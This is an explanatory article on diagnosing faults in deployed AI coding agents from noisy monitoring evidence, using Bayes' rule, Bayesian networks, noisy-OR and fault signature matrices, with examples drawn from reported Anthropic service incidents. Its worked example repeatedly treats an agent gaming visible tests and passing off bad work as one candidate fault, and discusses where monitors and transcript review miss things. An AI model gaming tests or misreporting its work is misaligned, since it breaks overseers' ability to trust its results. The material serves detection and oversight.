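# Diagnosing faults in deployed AI systems from partial, noisy monitoring evidence

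## Faults, symptoms and operating conditions

Fault diagnosis means working out what is wrong with a system from the signs an observer can see. Physicians use fevers and laboratory tests, mechanics use engine noise, and control engineers use sensor readings from industrial plants. Operators of deployed AI systems now face the same task. They run a model together with a lot of ordinary software and record the system's outputs. Sometimes these records show that something has gone wrong without showing what it is.

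A company might deploy a coding agent, which is a language model with access to the company's code and to tools for editing files and running programs. The agent receives a request, changes the code, runs the tests in the repository, which it can read, and submits the result. The company also keeps a second set of tests, the hidden checks, which the agent cannot read and which run only after submission. For months the two sets give matching results. Then, over one week, hidden checks start to fail on submissions that pass all the visible tests.

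At least four explanations fit. Training may have taught the model to write code that satisfies the tests it can see rather than the request. A new version of the test-running tool may return stored results from an earlier run, so broken code appears to pass. The software that manages the agent's working memory may drop half the requirements partway through a long job. Or the submissions may be fine, and a colleague may have changed the product last week without updating the hidden checks.

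### The vocabulary

A fault is the underlying defect or disposition that makes a system behave wrongly, and operators usually cannot observe it directly. The test-fitting habit, the stale results and the lost requirements are all faults. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), gives the standard definition in control engineering, which is an unpermitted deviation of a property or parameter from the system's acceptable, usual or standard condition. An engineer can look up the standard condition of a valve, but nobody has such a specification for a language model, so "disposition" here includes tendencies that people know only through their effects. The glossary defines a failure more narrowly, as a permanent interruption of what the system is able to do. The coding agent has not failed in that sense, because it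 still answers promptly and hands in code.

A symptom is an observable sign that a fault may be present, such as a submission that fails the hidden checks. A monitor is any test, detector or reviewer that reports, with some error rate, whether a symptom is present. The hidden checks are a monitor, and if they are out of date, they will report a symptom that does not exist.

An operating condition is a circumstance of use, such as a recent software update or an unusually long task, that changes how likely faults or symptoms are. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an example. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how traffic was distributed across servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16%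 of requests. The traffic change was an operating condition that exposed many more requests to the existing routing error. Because such changes are routine, the engineers did not immediately connect it with the surge in complaints.

Fault detection means deciding that something is wrong, and fault identification means deciding which fault it is. *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* adds a step between them called isolation, which finds the class and location of the fault, and limits identification to finding its type, size and cause. With an AI agent, where the fault is and what it is tend to be one question, so "identification" can cover both.

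How far apart detection and identification can lie became plain in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Users had complained since early March that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning per task, to cut long waits.
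- On March 26 it shipped a change to clear old reasoning, once, from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing recur on every later turn, and the agent carried on with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The idle-session bug alone took more than a week to find and confirm. It had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only under one operating condition, after a session had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, so engineers often could not reproduce it. It also caused several symptoms: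 forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices and, Anthropic believes, the separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

### What operators collect, and what it leaves out

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and sorts the information used in monitoring into eleven kinds. For an agent, most of this information consists of changes in the inputs, checks on the outputs, tool errors, transcripts and user reports.

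Input drift is a change in what people send to the system compared with some reference period, for instance a jump in the share of requests that concern an unfamiliar programming language. Operators watch it largely because the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so drift in the data stands in for a measure of performance, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper distinguishes this data drift from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Concept drift is much closer to what an operator wants to know, but only two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review monitor it. That review also states that detecting drift establishes neither its cause nor its consequences. An agent can cope well with shifted inputs, and it can also get worse while the inputs stay the same, as may happen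 in the hidden-check case.

Output checks give more direct evidence because they examine the work itself. They include tests, fixed rules and, increasingly, a second language model that grades the first. A check covers only what its author thought to check, and a grading model's score is a proxy for the judgement of a user or an expert. Checks can also miss a real decline because the agent corrects its own mistakes as it works. Anthropic gave this as one reason its evaluations missed the problems of August 2025. In the 2026 episode, weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the instruction to be brief. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one by one.

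Tool errors (crashes, timeouts, rejected commands) are easy to count and to place in time, but counting them misses tools that return a wrong answer without an error. A test runner that serves stale results, for example, logs no errors. An agent can also loop, make invalid tool calls or take an unsafe step and still give a correct final answer, so operators also keep the full record of what the agent did.

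Having a person or another model review those transcripts gives the richest evidence and costs the most. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call of its agents would face impractical bills and would still lack the records held by other companies. A cheaper method is to run a light check on all traffic and reserve the expensive analysis for whatever it flags. They report that Anthropic used this method to cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. However, the method limits diagnosis, because a run that passes the light check may never get a closer look. Privacy rules also restrict the available evidence. In 2025 Anthropic's own controls limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback,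 including some they needed to reproduce the bugs. A transcript may also omit the reason for an action, which is a serious problem when the misconduct is deliberate.

User reports are the messiest signal. In both Anthropic episodes, early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. In 2025 they also contradicted one another, because a user whose request had once gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others noticed nothing. Reports come only from users who notice a problem and write in, and they describe what those users experienced rather than its cause. Yet Anthropic credits users with helping it isolate the causes both times. Users would probably be slow to report the hidden-check problem, since code that passes its visible tests looks finished.

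Combining the signals still leaves some gaps in monitoring. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the business process that uses the output. None of their 94 sources covers monitoring at all five layers, and only eight cover it at four.

### What one alarm is worth

Since every monitor makes mistakes, an alarm changes the probability of a fault without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The probability of the fault before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

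posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the alarm if the fault is present ÷ chance of the alarm if it is absent)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the test-fitting fault is present in 1% of the coding agent's runs, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs but also 5% of healthy ones. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The posterior odds after an alarm are therefore 18 to 99, a probability of 18 ÷ 117, or about 15%.

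Of 10,000 runs, 100 have the fault, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy runs, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are therefore real, or about 15%, although many people expect something near 90%. This is the base-rate effect. Healthy runs are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate would therefore help more than catching more faults. Catching every faulty run, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%, would raise the posterior probability of a fault after an alarm to only about 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, with the catch rate still at 90%, would raise it to about 48%.

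A run with no alert also makes the fault less likely. The monitor raises no alert on 10 faulty runs and 9,405 healthy ones, so the probability of the fault drops from 1% to about 0.1%.

Operating conditions change the prior probability of a fault. If the fault were present in 10% of runs in the week after an update, the prior odds would be 1 to 9, and the same alarm from the same monitor would raise them to 2 to 1, a 67% probability that the fault is present. An operator who ignores the update would treat the alarm as weak evidence of a rare problem, even though the fault is more likely present than not.

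All of this concerns detection. For identification, the rule has to compare one fault with another, and a good detector may not help with that. If the test-fitting habit and the stale test results would each trip the hidden checks 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the alarm doesn't change their relative odds. Telling them apart requires evidence that is more likely under one fault than the other, and a model that links several faults to several symptoms.

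### Two ways to model a system

One family of methods, called abductive or fault-model diagnosis, models what every fault would produce. According to *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a dissertation partly about faulty weather sensors, these methods need a list of the possible faults and a model that predicts the observations for every combination of them, as well as for normal running. Ten faults that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations. Diagnosis then works backwards from the observations to the faults that would explain them, and the Bayesian version attaches a posterior probability to each candidate explanation. Bayesian networks, as usually applied to diagnosis, belong to this family. These methods give the operator a named fault, which is needed to choose a remedy. But the models take a long time to build and debug, and the methods cannot name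 a fault that is missing from the list.

The other family, consistency-based diagnosis, models only correct behaviour and looks for observations that contradict the model. For the coding agent, the model might be a single rule: if the agent, the test runner and the hidden checks are all working properly, code that passes the visible tests will also pass the hidden ones. The observations contradict this rule, so at least one of the three is faulty. In Ray Reiter's logical formulation, a diagnosis is any set of components such that assuming those are abnormal, and the rest normal, removes the contradiction. Assuming that every component is abnormal always removes it, so *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) prefers minimal diagnoses, which include no unnecessary components. Here that leaves three candidates, each with one suspect component.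 The method needs no catalogue of faults and can respond to one that nobody foresaw. But it does need a sound description of correct behaviour, which is hard to write for open-ended work such as programming, and on its own it does not identify what is wrong with the suspect component.

An example from Tematelewo shows how a little knowledge of the faults can help choose between competing diagnoses. A blocked rain gauge reports zero, as a working gauge does on most days. In an invented network of five gauges, two are blocked and read zero for five days while the other three record rain on four of those days. Checking each gauge against its two neighbours yields two equally small diagnoses: gauges A and B are faulty, or gauges A and D are. Both are consistent with the checks, so Tematelewo turns to the recorded amounts of rain. It chooses A and B because D had been reporting rain, and part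 of the fault model is that a blocked gauge does not.

How much consistency-based and abductive diagnosis differ depends on the system. *Practical Model-Based Diagnosis with Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2013) points out that consistency is the weaker requirement, because the explanations consistent with the observations include all those that would produce them, plus others. *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* finds the two approaches equivalent when the model is deterministic, so this result does not apply to an agent that can answer the same request differently on two occasions.

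### Why the name of the fault matters

The remedy depends on which explanation of the failing hidden checks is correct. If training taught the model to fit visible tests, the developer has to retrain it, and rolling back the test runner won't help. If the new test runner returns stale results, rolling it back fixes the problem in an afternoon, while retraining the model would cost far more and leave the broken tool in place. If the model is deliberately passing off bad work as good, the operator may have to withdraw it until someone knows how widespread the behavior is.

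The Anthropic episodes support this. In 2025 the company corrected the routing, removed a bad server configuration and changed the method for picking the next word. In 2026 it restored a default, fixed a bug and deleted an instruction. None of these fixes involved retraining, which would have helped little because a new model would have been served through the same faulty routing.

Current practice is poorly suited to this kind of matching. Naveed and colleagues found that automated responses are mainly blocking bad outputs and retraining, usually triggered by a preset condition rather than an established cause. Finding the root cause across interacting components was the most commonly reported difficulty, appearing in 31 of their 94 sources, and few of the tools address it directly. Naveed and colleagues recommend a catalogue that maps each diagnosed cause, with its severity, to an action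 such as isolating a data source, switching to a fallback model or rolling back a release. The proposal is sensible, but the evidence across the field is thin. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

Operators don't always need to be certain of a fault before acting on it. Suppose a remedy works fully if the fault is present and causes the same loss whether or not it is. At a posterior of 15%, the remedy is worth applying, on average, when the loss it prevents is more than about 6.7 times the loss it causes. Rerunning the hidden checks or undoing yesterday's update will often meet this condition. Withdrawing a model on which a whole company depends may not, unless the possible harm is very large. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic rolled back a change on Sonnet 4 even though its engineers,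 after extensive investigation, could not reproduce one of the three bugs on that model.

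## How a Bayesian network turns symptoms into probable faults

Bayes' rule in its simplest form gives the probability of one fault given one alarm. An operator usually has several alarms, several faults that could have set off each one, and some knowledge of recent updates and workloads. A Bayesian network, or belief network, applies the rule to all of this at once. It is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable and arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it directly. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it. Once the operator enters the evidence, the tables determine the posterior probability of every fault.

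### Three layers

Many diagnostic networks put operating conditions in a top layer, faults in the middle and symptoms at the bottom, with the arrows pointing down. Ratnapinda and Druzdzel, in *Passive Construction of Diagnostic Decision Models*, describe one for the help desk of a university computing lab. A busy lab makes the printer more likely to be out of paper, and the symptoms are an empty tray and a print job that never appears. Their program built the network from logged cases, and after 400 cases its first suggestion was right 83% of the time. The setting was fairly easy, though, because five of the 21 problems made up more than 70% of the cases and the log recorded only one problem per case.

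A network of the same shape can model the coding agent with the failing hidden checks. The top layer holds one condition, a recent update to software that the agent depends on (U). The middle layer holds three faults: a changed tool interface that the agent no longer uses correctly (T), task state lost when the memory software drops part of the request (S), and gaming of the visible tests (G). The bottom layer holds three symptoms: failed hidden checks (H), a flag from a monitor that reads transcripts (M), and a spike in tool errors (C). The update makes T more likely. T can cause H and C, S can cause all three symptoms, and G can cause H and M.

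The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per node:

P(U, T, S, G, H, M, C) = P(U) × P(T | U) × P(S) × P(G) × P(H | T, S, G) × P(M | S, G) × P(C | T, S)

The vertical bar means "given". A single table covering all 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no variables would need 127 numbers, because the last follows from the rest. The seven small tables in the product need 21. In *A Bayesian paradigm for aircraft operational capability assessment and improved fault diagnostics*, Sanz López, Siddiolo and colleagues use the same factorisation for an aircraft's fuel and hydraulic systems, partly because it still gives an answer when some readings are missing.

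The model needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out some arrows, and each omission is an assumption. Omitting the arrow from G to C assumes that gaming the tests does not itself make tools fail. Omitting arrows among the faults assumes that finding one fault does not change the probability of the others unless a symptom they can both cause has been observed. Omitting an arrow between H and M assumes that the two symptoms are independent once the state of every fault is known.

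Assumptions of this last kind are often wrong. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes a network from the 1980s for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. The expert first treated records of cold weather as the cause of both cold stress in the orchard and reports of cold stress in the region. He later realised that the stress and the reports were correlated even when the weather records were known. The network had left out the actual cold stress in the region, which nobody had observed directly. Adding it as a hidden node restored the independence.

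### Two ways a condition can act

The apple tree example also shows why conditions need their own layer. Cold or waterlogged soil makes a root infection by the fungus phytophthora more likely, and it also damages roots without any infection. Similarly, a dependency update can change a tool's interface, which raises the prior of T (an arrow from U to T). It can also cause a burst of tool errors while services restart, although nothing is wrong with the agent or its tools (an arrow from U to C). An operator who draws only the first arrow will blame T for errors that the restart caused.

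Older networks often did not represent conditions. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013) lists this among the limits of a medical network with only diseases and findings. That network treats a history of alcoholism as a finding, although it tends to cause cirrhosis of the liver rather than result from it. The direction of the arrow affects the answer. Suppose an update can break both the tool interface and the memory software. If the model treats the update as a symptom of those two faults, confirming one fault makes the other less likely, because either alone would explain the update. If the model treats the update as a cause, a known update makes both faults more likely, and confirming one does not make the other less likely.

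### Noisy-OR and the leak

The table for H has eight entries, one for each combination of T, S and G. With ten possible faults it would have 1,024, and hardly anyone could say how often the checks fail when only faults two, five and nine are active. The usual solution is the noisy-OR rule, which needs only a link strength for each fault and a single leak probability. The link strength is the chance that the fault, acting alone, produces the symptom. The leak is the chance that the symptom appears when no listed fault is active.

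The rule works through absence. A symptom stays away only if every active fault fails to produce it and the leak does not produce it either. If these failures are independent, their chances multiply:

P(symptom absent | faults) = (1 − leak) × the product, over the active faults, of (1 − link strength)

Suppose the hidden checks have a leak of 0.02, S has a link strength of 0.4, and G has a link strength of 0.8. With both faults active, the checks pass with probability 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.12, and fail with probability 0.88.

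For a symptom with n possible causes, the rule needs n + 1 numbers, while the full table needs 2ⁿ. With ten causes, that means 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The coding-agent network is small, so its total falls only from 21 to 15. The same rule can also govern the faults. *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (2020) applies it twice in a medical network, from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms, with a leak at each step. For example, if a fault has a 2% chance of arising on its own and the link from an update to that fault has a strength of about 0.18, the fault has a 20% chance of being present after an update. For variables with several levels, such as absent, mild, moderate and severe, *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013) uses a generalisation called noisy-MAX, in which the symptom takes the highest level that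 any of its causes produces.

Henrion's orchard example provides a small test of whether the noisy-OR shortcut distorts the probabilities. The expert had already estimated the probability of late-season growth for every combination of three causes. He put it at 0.1 with no cause present, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone, 0.8 after late pruning alone and 0.9 after both. Noisy-OR, using only the first three figures, gives 0.91 for the fourth. For another symptom, a loss of fine root hairs, noisy-OR needed five numbers instead of 18, and the largest discrepancy was 0.15. The expert's estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies, so the test shows that noisy-OR matches how an expert believes causes combine, but not that software faults combine that way.

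The rule is also limited by its assumption, explained in *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), that causes never interfere destructively. One active cause is enough to produce the symptom, and a second can only make it more likely. This assumption is natural for diseases, which by definition tend to be sufficient causes of their symptoms, but it is less safe for an agent. An agent that has lost half of its instructions may never reach the step that calls the broken tool, so S would suppress the tool errors that T normally causes. Ratnapinda and Druzdzel describe an extended rule, the DeMorgan gate, that allows for such inhibitors, although their own program used only causes that promote a symptom.

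The leak covers causes outside the model, including a monitor's false alarms. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) uses a network with nine faults that could keep a car from starting, and it adds leaks because any such network is incomplete. An engineer who reports how often hidden checks fail when G is the only listed fault present will give about 80.4%, which already includes the 2% leak. Henrion's correction recovers the link strength: 1 − (1 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.02) = 0.80. Without this correction, the model counts the leak again for every active fault. The error is trivial here but can be serious for a monitor with many false alarms.

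### An invented example in full

All the numbers in this example are invented and describe single runs of the coding agent. A dash means the model has no arrow.

| | Prior | H: hidden checks fail | M: transcript monitor flags | C: tool errors spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | – | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| T: changed tool interface | 0.02 (0.20 after an update) | 0.3 | – | 0.9 |
| S: lost task state | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
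| G: gaming of visible tests | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.6 | – |

Three faults can combine in eight ways, and the next table lists them all. It splits a million runs with no recent update among the eight combinations according to the priors. The noisy-OR rule gives the chance of each symptom in each row, and multiplying across the row gives the number of runs that show all three symptoms. The last column repeats the calculation for a million runs after an update.

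| Faults present | Runs, no update | Chance of H | Chance of M | Chance of C | H, M and C, no update | H, M and C, after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 912,380 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 27 | 22 |
| T | 18,620 | 0.314 | 0.030 | 0.905 | 159 | 1,587 |
| S | 48,020 | 0.412 | 0.224 | 0.335 | 1,485 | 1,212 |
| G | 18,620 | 0.804 | 0.612 | 0.050 | 458 | 374 |
| T and S | 980 | 0.588 | 0.224 | 0.934 | 121 | 1,206 |
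| T and G | 380 | 0.863 | 0.612 | 0.905 | 182 | 1,816 |
| S and G | 980 | 0.882 | 0.690 | 0.335 | 200 | 163 |
| T, S and G | 20 | 0.918 | 0.690 | 0.934 | 12 | 118 |

To find the posterior of a fault, add up the rows that contain it and divide by the column total. Without an update, about 2,643 runs in a million show all three symptoms, and G is present in 852 of them, or 32%. To use less evidence, leave out the columns for the symptoms not yet observed. With H alone, for example, G is present in 16,181 of 60,637 runs. The results are:

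| Evidence | T | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| H | 11% | 35% | 27% |
| H and M | 3% | 34% | 65% |
| H, M and C | 18% | 69% | 32% |
| H, M, C and a known update | 73% | 42% | 38% |

When the hidden checks fail, all three faults become more likely, since each can cause the failure. S is now more likely than G, which ranks second. G has twice the link strength, but S was two and a half times as common to begin with. The chance that the model is gaming is about one in four, so an operator who accused it of gaming at this point would probably be wrong. There is also a 30% chance that no listed fault is present and the failure came from the leak.

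**The transcript monitor raises a flag.** The probability of G rises from 27% to 65%. The monitor flags 61% of runs in which G is the only fault, 22% of those with S alone, and 3% of those with T alone or with no fault. T's probability therefore loses most of its earlier gain. S's probability barely changes, because its 22% flag rate is close to the average among runs whose hidden checks fail.

**Tool errors spike.** S doubles to 69%, because tool errors are 6.7 times as likely with S alone as with G alone. G falls back to 32%, although the model has no arrow between G and C, and the spike on its own would have left G at exactly 2%. G falls because either S or G could have caused the earlier alarms from the hidden checks and the transcript monitor, and the more probable S is, the less G is needed to explain them. T rises from 3% to 18% because it is the strongest cause of tool errors.

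In this effect, called explaining away, one fault becomes less likely when another is found to account for the same symptom. After H alone, the probability of G is 27%. If engineers then confirm from the memory logs that the agent lost half its requirements (S), that probability drops to about 4%. This is still above G's 2% prior, because the two faults can occur together and having both makes a failure more likely. If the logs instead rule out S, the probability of G rises to about 39%. If the hidden checks had never failed and no other alarm had gone off, the same logs would not have changed the probability of G.

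**The operator learns of an update.** The operator had assumed there was no update, but the deployment log shows one from the night before. This raises the prior probability of T from 2% to 20%. The three symptoms together multiply the odds of T by about 10.7, so its posterior probability rises from 18% to 73%. The update affects the other two faults only through T. Given the symptoms, S has a probability of 28% if T is present and 78% if T is absent. As T becomes more likely, the probability of S falls from 69% to 42%, because a broken interface accounts for the tool errors that had been evidence for S.

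The probability of G rises instead, from 32% to 38%. T explains the tool errors well, but it explains the failed hidden checks only moderately and the flagged transcript not at all. Now that S is less likely, G becomes the better explanation for the flag. Finding an innocent explanation for one symptom has therefore made the most worrying fault slightly more likely, and an operator relying on intuition could easily expect the opposite.

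These figures assume that an update can cause tool errors only by changing the interface. Suppose we add the second arrow, so that in half of all runs after an update, restarting services causes a spike by itself. With the same evidence, T falls from 73% to 42%, S falls from 42% to 35%, and G rises to 53%, so adding this one arrow changes the most probable fault from T to G. The tool errors are now weak evidence for either T or S because the update could have produced them with no fault present.

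### When a fault is missing from the model

A builder who leaves out a fault can try to cover it with the leak. Pradhan and colleagues give a formula for this, which they use when cutting a small network out of a large one. It folds the removed cause into the leak of each symptom that the cause could produce. Removing S from the coding-agent model would raise the leak from 0.02 to about 0.04 for H, from 0.03 to about 0.04 for M, and from 0.05 to about 0.06 for C. When no evidence has been observed, each symptom is then exactly as probable as it was before the removal.

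The reduced model gives a different diagnosis, however. With no update and all three symptoms present, it gives G a probability of 71%, while the full model gives 32%. Leaks are independent, so the reduced model treats a failed check, a flagged transcript and a burst of tool errors as having separate causes unless a listed fault connects them. Lost task state connects all three in the full model. Removing it shifts much of the probability to gaming, and an operator might retrain or withdraw a model because of a bug in its memory software. A leak suits scattered causes that each affect one symptom, but a fault that affects several symptoms needs its own node, as Henrion's regional cold does.

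### The likeliest fault and the likeliest set of faults

A network can give the probability of each fault separately, whatever else is wrong. *A probabilistic approach to hierarchical model-based diagnosis* (Srinivas, 2013) converts a device's circuit diagram into a Bayesian network and computes the probability that each component is working or broken. *Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to system fault diagnostics* (Lampis, 2010) uses the posterior probability of each component failure to judge what caused the symptoms in a water tank and a fuel rig. These probabilities need not add up to 100%, because several components can be broken at once. In the coding-agent example, they add up to about 152% after the update.

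A network can also give the single most probable set of faults, which can differ from the faults that are most probable individually. With all three symptoms and a known update, T and G together have the largest count in the last column of the big table, with 1,816 of 6,498 runs, or 28%. T alone has 24%, and S alone and the pair T and S have about 19% each. The most probable set therefore includes G and leaves out S, even though S has a higher individual probability (42%) than G (38%). This happens because the probability of S is spread over several sets, while most of G's comes from T and G together.

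Which result to use depends on the decision. An operator deciding whether to inspect the memory software needs the probability of S, which is 42%. T and G together are the best available explanation of the whole incident, but that explanation has a 72% chance of being wrong in some respect. Reporting it as "the diagnosis" would hide both that uncertainty and the substantial chance that S is present.

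Many simpler methods avoid the problem by assuming that exactly one fault is present. In the example, this means keeping only the rows where T, S or G occurs alone. Before the update is known, the restricted method gives S 71%, G 22% and T 8%. This ranking matches the full model's, but the probabilities don't reflect the right amount of doubt. After the update is known, the method gives T 50%, S 38% and G 12%. G falls by almost half, whereas it rises in the full model, because if only one fault can be present, any evidence for a broken interface counts as evidence against gaming.

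The assumption does the most harm when a condition makes one fault common. In the example, the chance that two or more faults are present rises from 19% without the update to 51% with it. If engineers confirmed T, fixed the interface and closed the case, there would still be a 41% chance of gaming. Real incidents can also have several causes at once, as when three separate, overlapping changes led to the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026.

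### Why exact answers become expensive

Listing every combination works for three faults, but 30 faults would need more than a billion rows. Researchers ran into this problem in medicine with a network called QMR-DT.

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) was a large diagnostic program for internal medicine that grew out of the Internist-1 project at the University of Pittsburgh. It weighed evidence by heuristic rules. Heckerman and other researchers at Stanford recast its knowledge base as a Bayesian network called QMR-DT, for "decision-theoretic". The network has two layers, diseases and findings, joined by leaky noisy-OR. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (2013) gives its size as 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, or roughly ten possible diseases per finding; other papers count up to about 600 diseases. Specifying the whole network takes about 45,000 numbers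 with noisy-OR, compared with more than four million with full tables.

Compact tables do not make the calculation short. The number of possible disease combinations is 2⁵³⁴, which has 161 digits. Heckerman's algorithm, Quickscore, which dates from 1989, avoids the list by exploiting the way noisy-OR treats absent findings. In the coding-agent example without an update, the chance that the hidden checks do not fail is

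0.98 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.3) × (1 − 0.05 × 0.4) × (1 − 0.02 × 0.8) = 0.939

The calculation has one factor for the leak and one for each fault, which includes the product of that fault's prior and link strength. The result matches the sum over all eight rows, but 500 faults would require only 501 factors instead of 2⁵⁰⁰ rows. The calculation is just as easy for several absent symptoms, because each fault still contributes a single factor.

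Symptoms that are present cost more, because the algorithm has to work out their probability from the chances of absence. For two of them,

P(H and M) = 1 − P(no H) − P(no M) + P(neither) = 1 − 0.939 − 0.949 + 0.903 = 0.015

Each term on the right is again a short product. Two present symptoms need four terms, and each further symptom doubles the number. To get the posterior probability of a fault, Quickscore repeats the sum with that fault held present, multiplies the result by the fault's prior probability and divides by the original sum. The work grows in proportion to n × m⁻ × 2^m⁺, where n is the number of diseases, m⁻ the number of findings known to be absent and m⁺ the number known to be present. The work now grows exponentially with the number of positive findings, which may be small, instead of the number of diseases, which is in the hundreds.

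Absent and present symptoms affect the calculation differently because of explaining away. An absent symptom lowers the probability of each possible cause separately, so faults that were independent beforehand remain so. When a symptom is present, evidence for one possible cause makes the others less likely, so the probability of each depends on all the others. Where many present symptoms share overlapping sets of causes, the calculation no longer splits into small parts.

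On a Macintosh II, Quickscore typically handled nine positive findings in under a minute. It took 15 minutes or less on a quarter of the 400 cases in a test library. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (2013) describes it as efficient for up to 15 positive findings. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) used 48 difficult cases from clinical teaching conferences, which had a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. Only four cases had 20 or fewer, about the most that exact methods could handle. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the late 1990s. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more positive findings in the same time.

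General-purpose exact algorithms did no better. They merge variables into clusters and take time exponential in the size of the largest cluster. In these cases, the median size of the largest cluster was 151.5 variables. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

### The usual approximations

Three families of approximation are in common use, and all of them have been tried on QMR-DT.

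Search methods look for the few sets of faults that carry most of the probability and limit how much the rest could contribute. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013) describes one such method, TopN. It works because combinations of more than five or six diseases are usually so improbable in advance that explaining the findings better cannot make up for it. Jaakkola and Jordan object that TopN was tested on cases with few diseases, which Quickscore could already solve, and that nobody can assume a sharp cut-off for difficult patients. The objection also applies to AI systems, because combinations of several faults may no longer be rare after a major update that changes many components at once.

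Likelihood weighting, a sampling method, draws many imaginary cases from the network and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. It gets as close to the exact answer as the operator wants if it runs for long enough, but it can be hard to know how long is enough. Jaakkola and Jordan ran an improved version twice on each of 48 cases, with 400,000 samples per run, and the two runs often disagreed about the probability of a disease. The true overall probability of the findings must lie within certain limits, and both runs gave estimates within those limits in only half of the cases.

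Variational methods replace the difficult formula for a present symptom with a simpler one that splits into a separate factor for each fault, then adjust it to fit as closely as possible. Jaakkola and Jordan treated the most important findings exactly and simplified the rest. On the four cases with known answers, the exact calculation took an average of 26.9 seconds, and their method took 0.11 seconds with eight findings treated exactly. The 20 most probable diseases all appeared within about the top 23 of its ranking. On the 24 harder cases where sampling had given consistent results, they appeared within about the top 30, compared with about the top 70 for a quick sampling run that took 30 times as long.

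The evidence from the harder cases is weaker because there were no exact answers to compare against. Jaakkola and Jordan instead compared their method with the long sampling runs, and they had used the method's own limits to choose which of those runs to trust. The method can also give guaranteed upper and lower limits for each disease, but across all 48 cases these were tight for only about a third of the diseases and uninformative for nearly half.

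Most operators of AI agents will not need any of this at first. Exact methods can easily handle a network with a few dozen faults and a dozen kinds of alarm. *Query-based Diagnostics*, by Agosta, Gardos and Druzdzel, reports that practical systems solve networks of hundreds or even thousands of variables within seconds, and that the real bottleneck is building the model. It also warns of trouble when more than about 15 causes point to one node. A general symptom such as "the user was dissatisfied" could easily have more causes than that, since almost any fault can produce it.

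Grouping components can keep the calculation small. Srinivas's method lets a modeller treat a subsystem as a single part with its own working and broken states, and compute the details inside it only if someone asks for them. For the coding agent, the test runner could be one such part, and its internal faults would enter the calculation only once the test runner as a whole was suspected.

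## When different faults produce the same symptoms

A Bayesian network can compute a probability for every fault and still leave two of them tied if the available monitors give the same results whichever of the two is present. More data from the same monitors will not break the tie.

### A table of faults against symptoms

Engineers often use a fault signature matrix to record which faults can cause which symptoms. Each fault has a row, each symptom has a column, and a 1 means that the fault can cause the symptom. The table below is a fault signature matrix for the coding agent. It keeps the three faults from the network and adds stale test results (R) and outdated hidden checks (O), which could also explain the failing hidden checks.

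| | H: hidden checks fail | M: transcript monitor flags | C: tool errors spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: changed tool interface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S: lost task state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G: gaming of visible tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R: stale test results | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| O: outdated hidden checks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

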